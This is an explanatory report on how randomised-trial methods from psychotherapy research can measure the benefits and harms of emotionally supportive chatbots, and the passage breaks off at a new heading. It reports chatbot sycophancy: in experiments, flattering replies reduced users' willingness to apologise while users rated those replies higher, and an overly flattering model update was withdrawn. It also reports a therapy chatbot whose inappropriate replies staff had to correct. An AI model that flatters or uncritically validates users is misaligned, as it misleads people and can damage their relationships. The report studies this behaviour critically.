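# Measuring the harms and benefits of emotionally supportive AI with psychotherapy trial methods

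## What emotionally supportive AI is, and how psychotherapy trials work

Emotionally supportive AI is any conversational AI that people use for comfort, companionship, therapy or advice on personal problems, whether or not its makers built it for that. People have used chatbots this way since the mid-1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, one of the first. The program picked keywords out of what a person typed and turned them into questions, so if someone mentioned their mother, it asked them to say more about her. Weizenbaum was surprised that people found ELIZA comforting even though it didn't understand what they typed, as Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) recount in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*.

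Feeling comforted is different from getting better, and psychotherapists have had to deal with this in their own work since at least the 1950s. Their main tool for doing so is the randomised controlled trial, which also works for chatbots. Researchers randomly assign people either to an intervention or to a comparison group, which gets something else or nothing, so that they can attribute later differences to the intervention.

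### The chatbots and their users

Some chatbots, such as Wysa and Woebot, are built specifically for mental health support. For years these programs followed rules and scripts, but newer ones use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can attempt almost any task a person can describe, including talking through a divorce. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI sell an ongoing relationship with a character the user picks or designs. In *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025) counted 110 companion platforms but concluded that relationships with general-purpose tools still dominate.

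In an autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 UK adults, 37% said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health, according to Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. Of these users, 66% had used general-purpose assistants and 29% had used purpose-built chatbots, or roughly 24% and 11% of all adults polled.

American figures are lower. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reported from the same research that 4% used them for companionship. Young people use chatbots more for emotional support. RAND Corporation researchers found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to one when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, according to The Washington Times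 (2026).

The numbers for companion apps are the least reliable. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 3% of US adults use Character.ai, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. But Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 35% of the 1,000 adults surveyed had tried a companion app, and 8% called themselves frequent users. The two results are hard to reconcile unless many of Verasight's respondents were thinking of ChatGPT. The company behind Replika reported more than 40 million users in 2025, a figure that *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) repeats, but that total may include people who signed up and never came back.

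Much of the disagreement between surveys comes from what they count. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counted 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users", nearly three times Pew's figure for emotional support. But its definition included using a chatbot for amusement, and only half of those counted agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings. That half is about 13% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure. How often people must use AI to be counted matters just as much. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a survey of 2,028 people in which 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year but only 8% did so weekly.

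Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to combine such surveys in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*. Published claims ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users, and they arrived at about 27%. The lowest figure came from Anthropic, which found that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional in nature. The share of people who have such conversations could be higher, because someone who mostly asks for help with spreadsheets can still bring a crisis to Claude once a month. Bodner and colleagues also found that polls which verified their respondents' identity averaged 19%, while the rest averaged 36%. The two sets of polls sampled different people, so bots and careless answers may explain only part of that gap. Probably about a tenth of American adults turn to chatbots for emotional support, and a higher share in Britain, but these estimates could be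 off by more than a factor of two.

Many people in this group are already unwell. Gawel (2026) reported in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that almost half of the adults with severe psychological distress who use generative AI go to it for help. Diel and colleagues surveyed 812 psychotherapy outpatients at a German university hospital, all with a diagnosed disorder, and found that 30% had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the users who answered a further question, 61% had turned to a chatbot in a personal crisis, and two-thirds of those found it unhelpful.

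Trials have mostly studied chatbots built for clinical use rather than general-purpose ones. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, note that existing reviews cover chatbots offered as clinical tools, usually with safeguards and professional oversight, whereas most reports of severe harm concern people using general-purpose chatbots alone. A good result for a supervised, purpose-built chatbot is therefore weak evidence about the effects of using ChatGPT alone.

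### A trial from recruitment to analysis

Researchers testing whether a chatbot eases depression advertise for volunteers and screen them, usually with a questionnaire called the PHQ-9. It has nine questions about how often, over the past two weeks, a person has had symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep or tiredness. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27, with higher totals meaning worse symptoms. By convention, mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. The last question is about thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. The GAD-7 works the same way for anxiety, with seven questions and a range of 0 to 21.

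Many trials use these two questionnaires because they take a couple of minutes and need no clinician. But they rely entirely on self-report, and someone who has grown fond of a chatbot may give answers that make it look more helpful than it was.

Trials often exclude anyone at immediate risk of suicide. This is a sensible precaution, but it also removes the people whom a bad reply could hurt most. Suppose 200 people with a score of 10 or more join. A computer then randomly assigns 100 to the chatbot and 100 to the comparison group.

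Trials assign people to groups at random because people who choose chatbots differ from people who don't. In the German clinic, chatbot users were 35 years old on average and non-users were 44, so comparing them would partly mean comparing younger patients with older ones. Random assignment spreads age, severity, motivation and everything nobody thought to measure roughly evenly across both groups. Following only chatbot users over time wouldn't show whether the chatbot helped either, because people tend to look for help when they feel at their worst, and many of them would have felt better two months later anyway.

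Before the trial starts, the researchers name a primary outcome, the one measurement on which they will judge the intervention. Here it is the PHQ-9 score after eight weeks. This stops them from measuring twenty things and reporting whichever came out well. With twenty independent measurements and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a chatbot with no effect has a 64% probability of appearing to work on at least one of them (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

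After eight weeks the chatbot group averages 9 points and the comparison group 12. To compare this 3-point gap with results on other questionnaires, researchers convert it into an effect size: the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 6, then

effect size = (12 − 9) / 6 = 0.5.

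If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the chatbot group is now better off than about 69% of the comparison group. By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. But the 0.5 is an estimate, and with 100 people in each group, its 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. A trial of this size can therefore show that the chatbot probably helps on average, but not whether the benefit is slight or substantial.

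All this assumes that everyone stays to the end, but in practice people drop out. Suppose the chatbot does nothing, so that both groups would finish at an average of 12. The 30 people in the chatbot group who feel worst, with an average of 16, get fed up and leave. The remaining 70 average 10.3. If the researchers compare only those 70 with the full comparison group, they will wrongly conclude that the chatbot helped, with an effect size of nearly 0.3.

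The standard defence against bias from dropout is intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers count every participant in their randomly assigned group, even someone who opened the chatbot once and deleted it. This understates what the chatbot does for people who use it faithfully. But it shows the practical effect of offering people the chatbot, and it keeps the two groups as alike as random assignment made them.

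It also requires final scores from the people who quit. Where those are missing, statisticians estimate them from the scores they do have, which works only if the people with missing scores did about as well as similar people who stayed. Ordinary psychotherapy research has the same problem. *No pain, no gain revisited* (2024), a Dutch study of patients' good and bad experiences in therapy (not a randomised trial), began with 130 patients and analysed 80, one of whom got significantly worse. The patients who dropped out had looked much like the others at the start, but that doesn't show how they were doing at the end.

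### How psychotherapy came to be tested this way

In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck published a short paper that therapists spent decades responding to. He pooled reports on more than 7,000 patients with what doctors then called neurosis. He found that 44% of those in psychoanalysis had improved, as had 64% of those in other, mixed kinds of therapy. For comparison, he used American records of two groups without psychotherapy: hospital patients who had received little beyond custodial care, and insurance claimants under the care of family doctors. He estimated that 72% of them had improved. If these figures are taken at face value, patients in therapy did no better than people without it, and perhaps worse.

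The comparison was weak because nobody had randomly assigned the patients to their groups, and because "improved" could mean discharge from hospital in one set of records and a therapist's own judgement in another. But the therapists' replies had the same weakness, since a clinic's report that two-thirds of its patients improved shows very little if two-thirds would have improved anyway. The solution was to run controlled trials.

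In 1966, Allen Bergin re-examined seven studies in which treated and untreated patients had come out about the same on average. *No pain, no gain revisited* recounts that he found a wider spread of scores among the treated patients, with more of them improving a lot and more getting worse. Suppose half of a treated group improves by 8 points and the other half worsens by 2. The average improvement is 3 points, the same as in an untreated group where everyone improves by 3. Someone who compares only the averages will conclude that the treatment does nothing, when it has helped half the patients and harmed the rest. Seven studies are limited evidence, but averages can hide harm in this way in any trial.

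Evidence emerged in the 1970s that well-meant help can also do harm on average. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study had randomly assigned boys at risk of delinquency either to counselling and individual services or to a control group. A first evaluation, in 1951, found essentially no effect. But when Joan McCord traced the participants about thirty years after the programme ended, those who had received help were more likely than the control group to have committed crimes, to have a psychiatric diagnosis or to have died young. Without the control group, these outcomes would have looked like a result of the risks the boys already faced.

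Researchers largely answered Eysenck with the many trials they ran after 1952. Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025) combined 1,029 studies with 85,952 patients in *Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*. They found an average effect size of 0.73 for depression and 0.86 for generalised anxiety. Across twelve problems, the averages ranged from 0.32 for psychosis to 1.25 for phobias. The size of the measured benefit depends partly on what the comparison group received, but few researchers now doubt that psychotherapy helps on average. Bergin's point about patients who get worse had far less influence on how researchers ran trials.

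### Why drug trials had to look for harm

Drug companies began monitoring harm because regulators required it of any company that wanted to sell a drug. In 1937, an American firm sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and about a hundred people died. Congress then required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, a 1962 law also required controlled evidence that drugs work and obliged companies to report side effects.

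A method of psychotherapy has no manufacturer and needs no marketing licence. States may license therapists, but no agency had to approve cognitive behavioural therapy before anyone could practise it, so for a long time no regulator asked about side effects. Harm was also easy to overlook because of the nature of the treatment. A patient with a phobia is expected to feel more anxious for a while when facing the feared thing, and when a depressed patient gets worse during therapy, the depression is the obvious explanation.

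*No pain, no gain revisited* cites a comparison of 45 trials, which found that reports of drug trials were 9 to 20 times more likely to mention adverse events (unwanted events during or after treatment) than reports of psychotherapy trials. In a review of 132 trials of psychological treatments, only 28 gave any information about adverse events. Reporting has since improved. A more recent review found that 60% of published, preregistered psychotherapy trials explicitly reported harmful events, though researchers still define and record them in different ways.

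Chatbots fall between these two traditions. Like a drug, a chatbot has a manufacturer, which can change it overnight for millions of people. But a company that sells a general-purpose assistant without making medical claims generally doesn't need to run a clinical trial first, no matter how many customers use it as a therapist. Researchers who do run chatbot trials tend to use questionnaires from psychotherapy and, like psychotherapy researchers, report average results.

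Even with an effect size of 0.5, the imaginary trial above could miss serious harms. A dozen participants could get much worse even if the average improvement were 3 points. The PHQ-9 has no question about whether someone has stopped seeing friends or can no longer get through an evening without the chatbot. A trial of 200 people will also almost certainly miss a harm that affects one user in ten thousand. Which measurements would show whether a chatbot helps or harms its users?

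## Choosing what counts as a benefit

Researchers can only find the benefits they measure, so they have to decide before a trial starts what they hope the chatbot will do, and for whom. Someone with panic attacks wants fewer of them, someone who has just moved to a new city may want company, and someone who has fallen out with her sister may want to make up. The same chatbot could ease the panic, do nothing for the loneliness and make the quarrel worse.

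### What each outcome can show

Symptom questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 are the natural choice for testing whether a chatbot treats depression or anxiety. Researchers can compare the results with those from decades of psychotherapy trials, and people who are ill usually want their symptoms to ease.

Symptom questionnaires work badly for people who are not ill, because scores can't go below zero and most people start close to it. Only about 5% of the general population score 10 or more on the GAD-7, according to *Using patient-reported outcome measures to assess psychological well-being*. If a typical user starts at 2, even a perfect chatbot could lower the score by only 2 points. Researchers can still use these questionnaires in healthy people to test whether a chatbot prevents illness, but the trial has to be large and long enough for a fair number of people in the comparison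 group to fall ill.

Wellbeing questionnaires leave more room for improvement. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 has five positive statements, such as having felt cheerful and in good spirits, and people rate how much of the past two weeks each was true. Each answer scores from 0 to 5, and the total is multiplied by 4 to give a score from 0 to 100. Averages in the general population often fall between 60 and 70, so most people can move in either direction. If chatbot users score higher than the comparison group, that supports the claim that the chatbot makes ordinary users feel better, but it doesn't show that the chatbot treats any disorder. A company couldn't fairly use such gains in students to advertise to people with severe depression.

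Daily functioning means being able to do things such as work, run a household and see friends. The Work and Social Adjustment Scale, for instance, asks five questions about how much a problem interferes with these activities and is scored from 0 to 40. Measuring functioning suits users whose problems already disrupt their lives, and it can show when a fall in symptoms isn't really an improvement. Suppose a man with social anxiety asks a chatbot every Friday whether it's all right to skip drinks with his colleagues, and the chatbot always reassures him. His GAD-7 score may well fall because he no longer faces what frightens him, but he is also seeing less and less of other people.

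In the editorial *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited*, Torous (2026) calls for measures beyond symptoms, including functioning, quality of life and safety. Much of the research falls far short of this. The editorial cites a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT in mental health, 83% of which had no human participants.

Loneliness matters most in trials of companion apps, which companies often sell as a remedy for it. A short version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale has three questions about how often people feel that they lack companionship, are left out or are isolated. A lower score suggests that users feel less alone, but it doesn't show why. They may have made friends, or the chatbot may have replaced friends they no longer call. Researchers therefore also need to measure users' contact with other people.

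Relationship quality is the hardest of these outcomes to measure. It matters to anyone who asks a chatbot about a partner, parent or colleague, and to that other person, who never agreed to take part in a trial. Researchers studying couples therapy often question both partners. Researchers who question only a chatbot's user hear one person's account of the relationship, and the chatbot may have just been agreeing with that account.

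### How large a change has to be

Once researchers have chosen a questionnaire, they need to decide how much change on it is worth having. Psychotherapy researchers commonly use three definitions:

- Response is a fall of at least half from the starting score.
- Remission is a final score in the range of people with few or no symptoms, which on the GAD-7 usually means 4 or less.
- The minimal important difference is the smallest change that patients would notice and care about. On the GAD-7 researchers often set it at 4 points, and on the PHQ-9 at 5.

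These definitions can disagree about the same person, as three invented GAD-7 results show.

| Start | End | Improved by 4 or more | Response | Remission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 | Yes | No | No |
| 10 | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | 4 | No | No | Yes |

The person who started at 18 improved the most but achieved neither response nor remission. The person who started at 6 counts as being in remission but may just have had a better fortnight.

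This happens in real data too. *Psychiatric hospitalization as a site of stigma reduction* (2026) followed patients on a hospital unit for mood disorders, 39 of whom completed the GAD-7 on arrival and at discharge. Their average score fell from 11.6 to 7.9. Fourteen met the definition of response and 17 met the definition of remission, so at least three of those in remission must have started below 8. A trial can avoid much of this confusion by admitting only people who score 10 or more at the start.

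Researchers estimate the minimal important difference by asking patients whether they feel better and finding the change in score at which they tend to say yes. Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough?*, interviewed 400 patients in British primary care four times, two weeks apart. Patients became more likely to report improvement once their GAD-7 score had fallen by about 1.5 points, much less than the usual threshold of 4. For patients with moderately severe symptoms, the researchers suggest a fall of about 20% as a rough guide, which is 3 points for someone who starts at 15. Patients with milder symptoms needed a larger percentage fall before they noticed an improvement, so no single threshold fits everyone, though 4 points is a reasonable convention.

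It also differs from reliable change, which is a change in one person's score too large to attribute to measurement error. Bischoff, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Establishment of a reliable change index for the GAD-7*, put the threshold at 6 points. One person's 4-point improvement could therefore be measurement error, even though an average improvement of 4 points across hundreds of people almost certainly isn't.

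With large numbers of people, the more common problem is that researchers can detect effects too small for anyone to care about. Suppose 2,000 people with anxiety join a trial and half of them get a chatbot. After eight weeks the comparison group has improved by an average of 2.0 points on the GAD-7 and the chatbot group by 2.6. The standard deviation of these changes is 5 points. The standard error, which measures how far the difference between the groups would typically stray by chance, is

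5 × √(1/1000 + 1/1000) ≈ 0.22.

The difference of 0.6 points is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.007). But the effect size is only 0.6 / 5 = 0.12, and the difference is less than a sixth of the 4-point threshold. The p-value indicates that the chatbot probably has some effect, but almost any effect will be statistically significant with enough participants.

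However, comparing an average with a threshold meant for individuals can hide a benefit to some of them. A difference of 0.6 could mean that everyone gained an extra 0.6 points, which nobody would notice, or that 15% of people gained an extra 4 points and the rest gained nothing. So it helps to count the people who cross the threshold as well. If the changes follow a bell curve in both groups, about 39.0% of the chatbot group improve by at least 4 points, compared with 34.5% of the comparison group. That is one extra person for every 22 who get the chatbot. This would be a small benefit from a course of weekly therapy, but it might be worth having from a free app that does little harm.

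Real chatbots seem to do somewhat better than this invented one. Torous cites a meta-analysis of 39 chatbot trials that found average effect sizes of 0.28 to 0.31 for depression and anxiety, close to the figures from 176 trials of mental health apps. With a standard deviation of 5, an effect size of 0.3 is 1.5 points on the GAD-7. That is well below the 4-point threshold but right at the one Kounali and colleagues found, so whether the typical benefit counts as noticeable depends heavily on the threshold.

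*An evaluation of large group cognitive behaviour therapy with mindfulness (CBTm) classes* used a stricter test, which required an average final GAD-7 score below 8, an improvement at least as large as the minimal important difference, and an effect size of at least 0.5. A chatbot with the average effect would not meet the effect size requirement.

### Satisfaction, time spent and preference

How often people return to a chatbot, how long they stay and how many replies they rate highly should not be treated as signs of benefit, although companies can easily collect plenty of this data. The best evidence for this comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter people too much.

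In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They instructed one version to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves.

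People who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. Judging by the confidence intervals, the effect sizes are roughly 0.6 and 0.26. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read either a flattering or a critical reply. Flattery lowered willingness to repair the relationship more in these experiments, by 1.34 and 1.04 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

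Yet participants preferred the flattering chatbot. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. If the researchers had measured only satisfaction, they would have concluded that it was the better adviser. Participants also described the two versions as objective equally often, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, so many probably didn't realise they were being flattered.

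The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the critical version making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral version is hard to build because people often took neutral replies as approval. They measured people's intentions minutes after the conversation but didn't check whether people later acted on them.

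Being less willing to apologise isn't always a harm. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gave some reason to think an apology was due, but in the live chats the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts and heard only one side. Someone whose partner bullies her should probably be less willing to apologise after the chat. These results show that people can prefer advice that isn't good, but not how often flattery damages real relationships.

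The same mistake can affect how companies build chatbots. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering, and admitted it had relied too heavily on short-term user feedback, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, though those models date from 2025 or earlier and current ones may behave differently.

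Time spent is just as hard to interpret, because people may use a chatbot more when it helps them or when they are getting worse. In a trial of Rosie, a chatbot that answers health questions from new and expectant mothers, heavier users slept half an hour longer than lighter users but scored 1.63 points higher on the GAD-7, an anxiety scale (Gallagher, 2026, *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*). Worried mothers may have asked more questions, or the answers may have given them more to worry about. The researchers also paid 50 cents per question, up to $45, so mothers may have asked some questions for the money.

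Average time can also hide the heavy users, who matter most. Torous cites data from more than 6,000 young Americans whose median use of generative AI apps was under a minute a day, while a small group used them for more than 40 minutes.

A reasonable reply to all this is that acceptability still matters, because a treatment nobody uses helps nobody. Suppose one chatbot improves GAD-7 scores by 4 points in people who stick with it, but only 20% do. Another improves them by 2 points, and 60% stick with it. If the people who quit gain nothing, the average benefits are

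0.20 × 4 = 0.8 points and 0.60 × 2 = 1.2 points.

A less effective chatbot can do more good overall if people like it enough to keep using it. An intention-to-treat analysis already accounts for this because it includes the people who quit. Satisfaction and use can then help explain why a chatbot worked or failed, but they are not extra evidence that it worked.

The Rosie chatbot shows that acceptability alone is weak evidence of benefit. A pilot study, *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, concluded that the chatbot was feasible, acceptable and appropriate, and depression scores fell more among its users than in the comparison group. A much larger trial later found no benefit for depression or anxiety. Torous writes that in 2026 it is rarely sufficient for a study to show mainly that people can use a technology or find it acceptable.

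A more philosophical objection is that adults can judge for themselves what is good for them. Someone whose boyfriend has just left her may want sympathy tonight, and may be right to want it. Comfort is a benefit, even if a small one, but researchers can measure it directly and report it as comfort. Whether someone liked the advice they got about a quarrel is a poor guide to whether it was good, especially if bad advice could also harm someone else.

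### Gains and protection against decline

A chatbot can also benefit people by keeping them from getting worse, even if they feel no better than before. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, found both kinds of benefit when they tested a wellbeing app called Flourish on 486 undergraduates at three American institutions in autumn 2024. The app combines a chatbot named Sunnie with short exercises, such as paying someone a compliment or listing three good things. Students who got the app were asked to use it at least two days a week. The rest were put on a waiting list and went without it during the trial. Both groups filled in questionnaires over six weeks.

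Cachia and colleagues found two patterns, which they call boosting and buffering. In boosting, the app group improved more than the waiting group. Sense of belonging and resilience rose in the app group and stayed roughly flat in the waiting group, while loneliness fell in both groups but faster among students with the app. In buffering, the app group stayed steady while the waiting group declined. This happened with mindfulness and, less clearly, with flourishing, a broad measure that covers meaning, engagement and relationships.

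Buffering is easy to miss without a comparison group. If the researchers had followed only the app's users, they would have seen no change in flourishing and concluded that the app did nothing for it. Researchers can just as easily credit a chatbot with an improvement that would have happened anyway. In *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, anxiety fell by a statistically significant 2.00 points among 15 chatbot users. But it also fell by 1.46 points among 13 mothers who got a book club instead, and the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance.

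Protection against decline also supports a narrower claim than a gain does. At most, the app may have helped students maintain their flourishing through a term. That advantage would have disappeared if the waiting group recovered over the holidays, but the trial ended too soon to show whether it did.

At week six of the Flourish trial, the app group reported more positive feelings than the waiting group, with an effect size of 0.33. Six of the eight main wellbeing measures showed a statistically significant difference in favour of the app, with p-values from 0.02 to 0.047. None of these differences would remain significant under the strictest correction for eight tests, which requires a p-value below 0.05 / 8 ≈ 0.006.

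Luck is harder to rule out than six out of eight would suggest, because the measures aren't independent. A student in a cheerful mood will give more positive answers to nearly all of them, and the students knew whether they had the app. Two of the researchers also work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. Small gains are plausible, but establishing them would take an independent trial.

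The groups showed no detectable difference in depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings in general. This may be because most of the students were not ill and so had little room to improve, but the trial still provides no evidence that Flourish treats depression.

### When to measure

Relief straight after a conversation is the easiest effect to study, since few people drop out within twenty minutes and not much else happens to them in that time. The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 cover the past two weeks, so researchers instead ask people to rate their mood at that moment. But this relief may not lead to lasting improvement. A woman might rate her mood at 4 out of 10 before each evening's chat and 6 afterwards. After two months she has felt better sixty times, but she still starts every evening at 4. The chats may be worth having for the temporary relief, but they haven't treated her low mood.

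Measuring too early can also make helpful conversations look harmful. A frank conversation about a quarrel may make someone feel worse that night but help her start speaking to her sister again by the weekend. Researchers studying advice should therefore contact people again after they have had time to act on it, as the AI Security Institute did in a trial described in a later section.

Most of the benefits that psychotherapists hope for take weeks to appear, so many trials measure outcomes after four to twelve weeks. That is long enough for a bad fortnight to pass and for people to try something new. But if people still have the chatbot when they fill in the last questionnaire, as they did in the Flourish trial, the results can't show what happens when they stop using it. The improvement may be more likely to last for someone who has learned to question her own gloomy predictions than for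 someone who mainly valued the company.

To tell these apart, researchers need to follow people for some months after their access to the chatbot ends. For example, a trial with 995 university students included a follow-up three months after a twelve-week programme ended, according to ReachMD. If people are likely to keep using a chatbot indefinitely, it makes more sense to let them keep access and measure the effects of long-term use.

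Long trials have their own problems. More people drop out, participants' lives change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and members of the comparison group may start using ChatGPT on their own. By the time the results appear, the chatbot may also be two or three generations out of date.

The large Rosie trial, which Norell and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open*, lasted a year and enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States. All were pregnant or caring for a baby under six months old. Half got Rosie and half got monthly children's books. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, November 2026) reported that the participants' average age was 32.6 and that half already had their baby when they joined.

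After twelve months, distress was almost the same in both groups. The chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7 (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96) and 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9 (−1.05 to 0.59). These intervals rule out an average benefit of much more than 1 point on either scale. Emergency visits, postnatal check-ups, contraception and sleep didn't differ clearly either. Among participants who were pregnant at the start, those in the chatbot group reported more pregnancy complications, but the researchers found no clear difference when they analysed all the time points together, and they regard it as a question for further study.

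This result doesn't rule out that chatbots can help distressed mothers. The median participant started with a GAD-7 score of 2 and a PHQ-9 score of 3, so at least half of them could not have improved by the minimal important difference on either scale. Rosie was also built to answer health questions, not to provide therapy.

The chatbot could still have protected mothers from becoming ill during a difficult year. A twelve-month trial is a sensible way to look for that, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether it did. Moderate to severe depression was 1.28 times as common in the chatbot group, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 2.36, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 30% reduction to more than a doubling.

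By contrast, a trial of Woebot, a purpose-built chatbot, found large improvements after six weeks, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Mental health chatbot Woebot shown to help with postpartum depression and anxiety*. The trial enrolled 184 women who were within six months of childbirth and had screened positive for depression or anxiety. These women had more room to improve, and Woebot gave them exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers also compared Woebot with a waiting list, whereas the mothers without Rosie got books and could contact the study's staff, which Norell and colleagues think may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

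## Choosing the comparison group

An effect size measures the gap between two groups, so it depends as much on what the comparison group receives as on what the chatbot does. A trial by Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, illustrates this. They randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety to six groups. Five groups took the same nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), while the sixth was on a waiting list. About once a week, four of the five also got written feedback on their exercises from either a therapist or an AI model.

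People who took the course were much less anxious afterwards than those on the waiting list (an effect size of 1.23). People who also got feedback did no better than those who took the course alone (the difference was 0.09, in favour of the course alone). If the researchers had compared the feedback groups only with the waiting list, they could easily have credited the feedback with a very large benefit that probably came from the course.

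### Waiting lists

A waiting list shows how much people would have improved without the chatbot. In *Anna vs. Judith* (2026), a trial of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety, GAD-7 scores fell in both therapy groups, with effect sizes of 0.71 and 0.43 from start to end. But compared with the waiting list, the effect sizes were only 0.12 and 0.06, and neither was statistically significant.

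Waiting lists cost almost nothing, and people are more willing to join a trial if everyone gets the chatbot eventually. But being on a waiting list can change how people would otherwise behave. Someone who expects help in two months may put off seeing a doctor or telling a friend how bad things are.

In 2014, Toshi Furukawa and colleagues combined trials of CBT for depression and found that people on waiting lists were less likely to improve than people who got no treatment and weren't waiting for it. The comparison was largely indirect. It relied on therapy having a bigger advantage over waiting lists than over no treatment, and the two sets of trials may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding suggests that being on a waiting list can keep people from improving, which makes any treatment tested against one look better.

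In the imaginary trial from the first section, the chatbot group finished at 9 on the PHQ-9 and the comparison group at 12, an effect size of 0.5. Suppose the comparison group was a waiting list, and that the same people would have reached 11 if nobody had promised them anything. With the same standard deviation of 6, the effect size against no treatment would be only

(11 − 9) / 6 ≈ 0.33.

A third of the apparent benefit would come from the waiting list.

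The best-known trial of a purpose-built generative chatbot used a waiting list as its comparison group. In 2025, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their co-authors tested Therabot, which their lab at Dartmouth College had built, on 210 American adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Some had more than one of these problems. The trial assigned 106 people to the chatbot and 104 to the waiting list. The chatbot group got daily prompts to use Therabot for four weeks, then kept it for another four weeks without prompts.

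| Effect size against the waiting list | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Generalised anxiety | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Weight concerns | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The figures for anxiety and weight concerns come from The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The depression figures are the difference in average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. All of the figures are imprecise. For example, the confidence interval for anxiety after four weeks runs from 0.38 to 1.30.

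These are large effects, but the waiting group improved a lot too. After eight weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 7.93 points in the Therabot group and 4.22 in the waiting group, so more than half of the Therabot group's improvement might have happened without the chatbot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports a 51% reduction in depression symptoms, which includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. In the same article, the senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, compares the results with those of the best cognitive therapy. The trial had no therapist-led group, so his comparison relies on other trials with different patients and comparison groups.

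Staff also read Therabot's replies after they were sent and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. According to Heinz and colleagues, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot's replies, such as when it gave medical advice. About 100 people used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages. If nobody needed more than one correction, about one in eight users received one.

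The trial therefore tested a chatbot plus the people watching it. Staff intervened so rarely that they probably had little effect on the average improvement, but they may have greatly affected the safety record, because one unanswered message about suicide could matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. If a company plans to release a chatbot without staff monitoring it, a fairer test would let staff step in only in emergencies and have them record every other reply they would have corrected.

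### Expectation, blinding and developers' stakes

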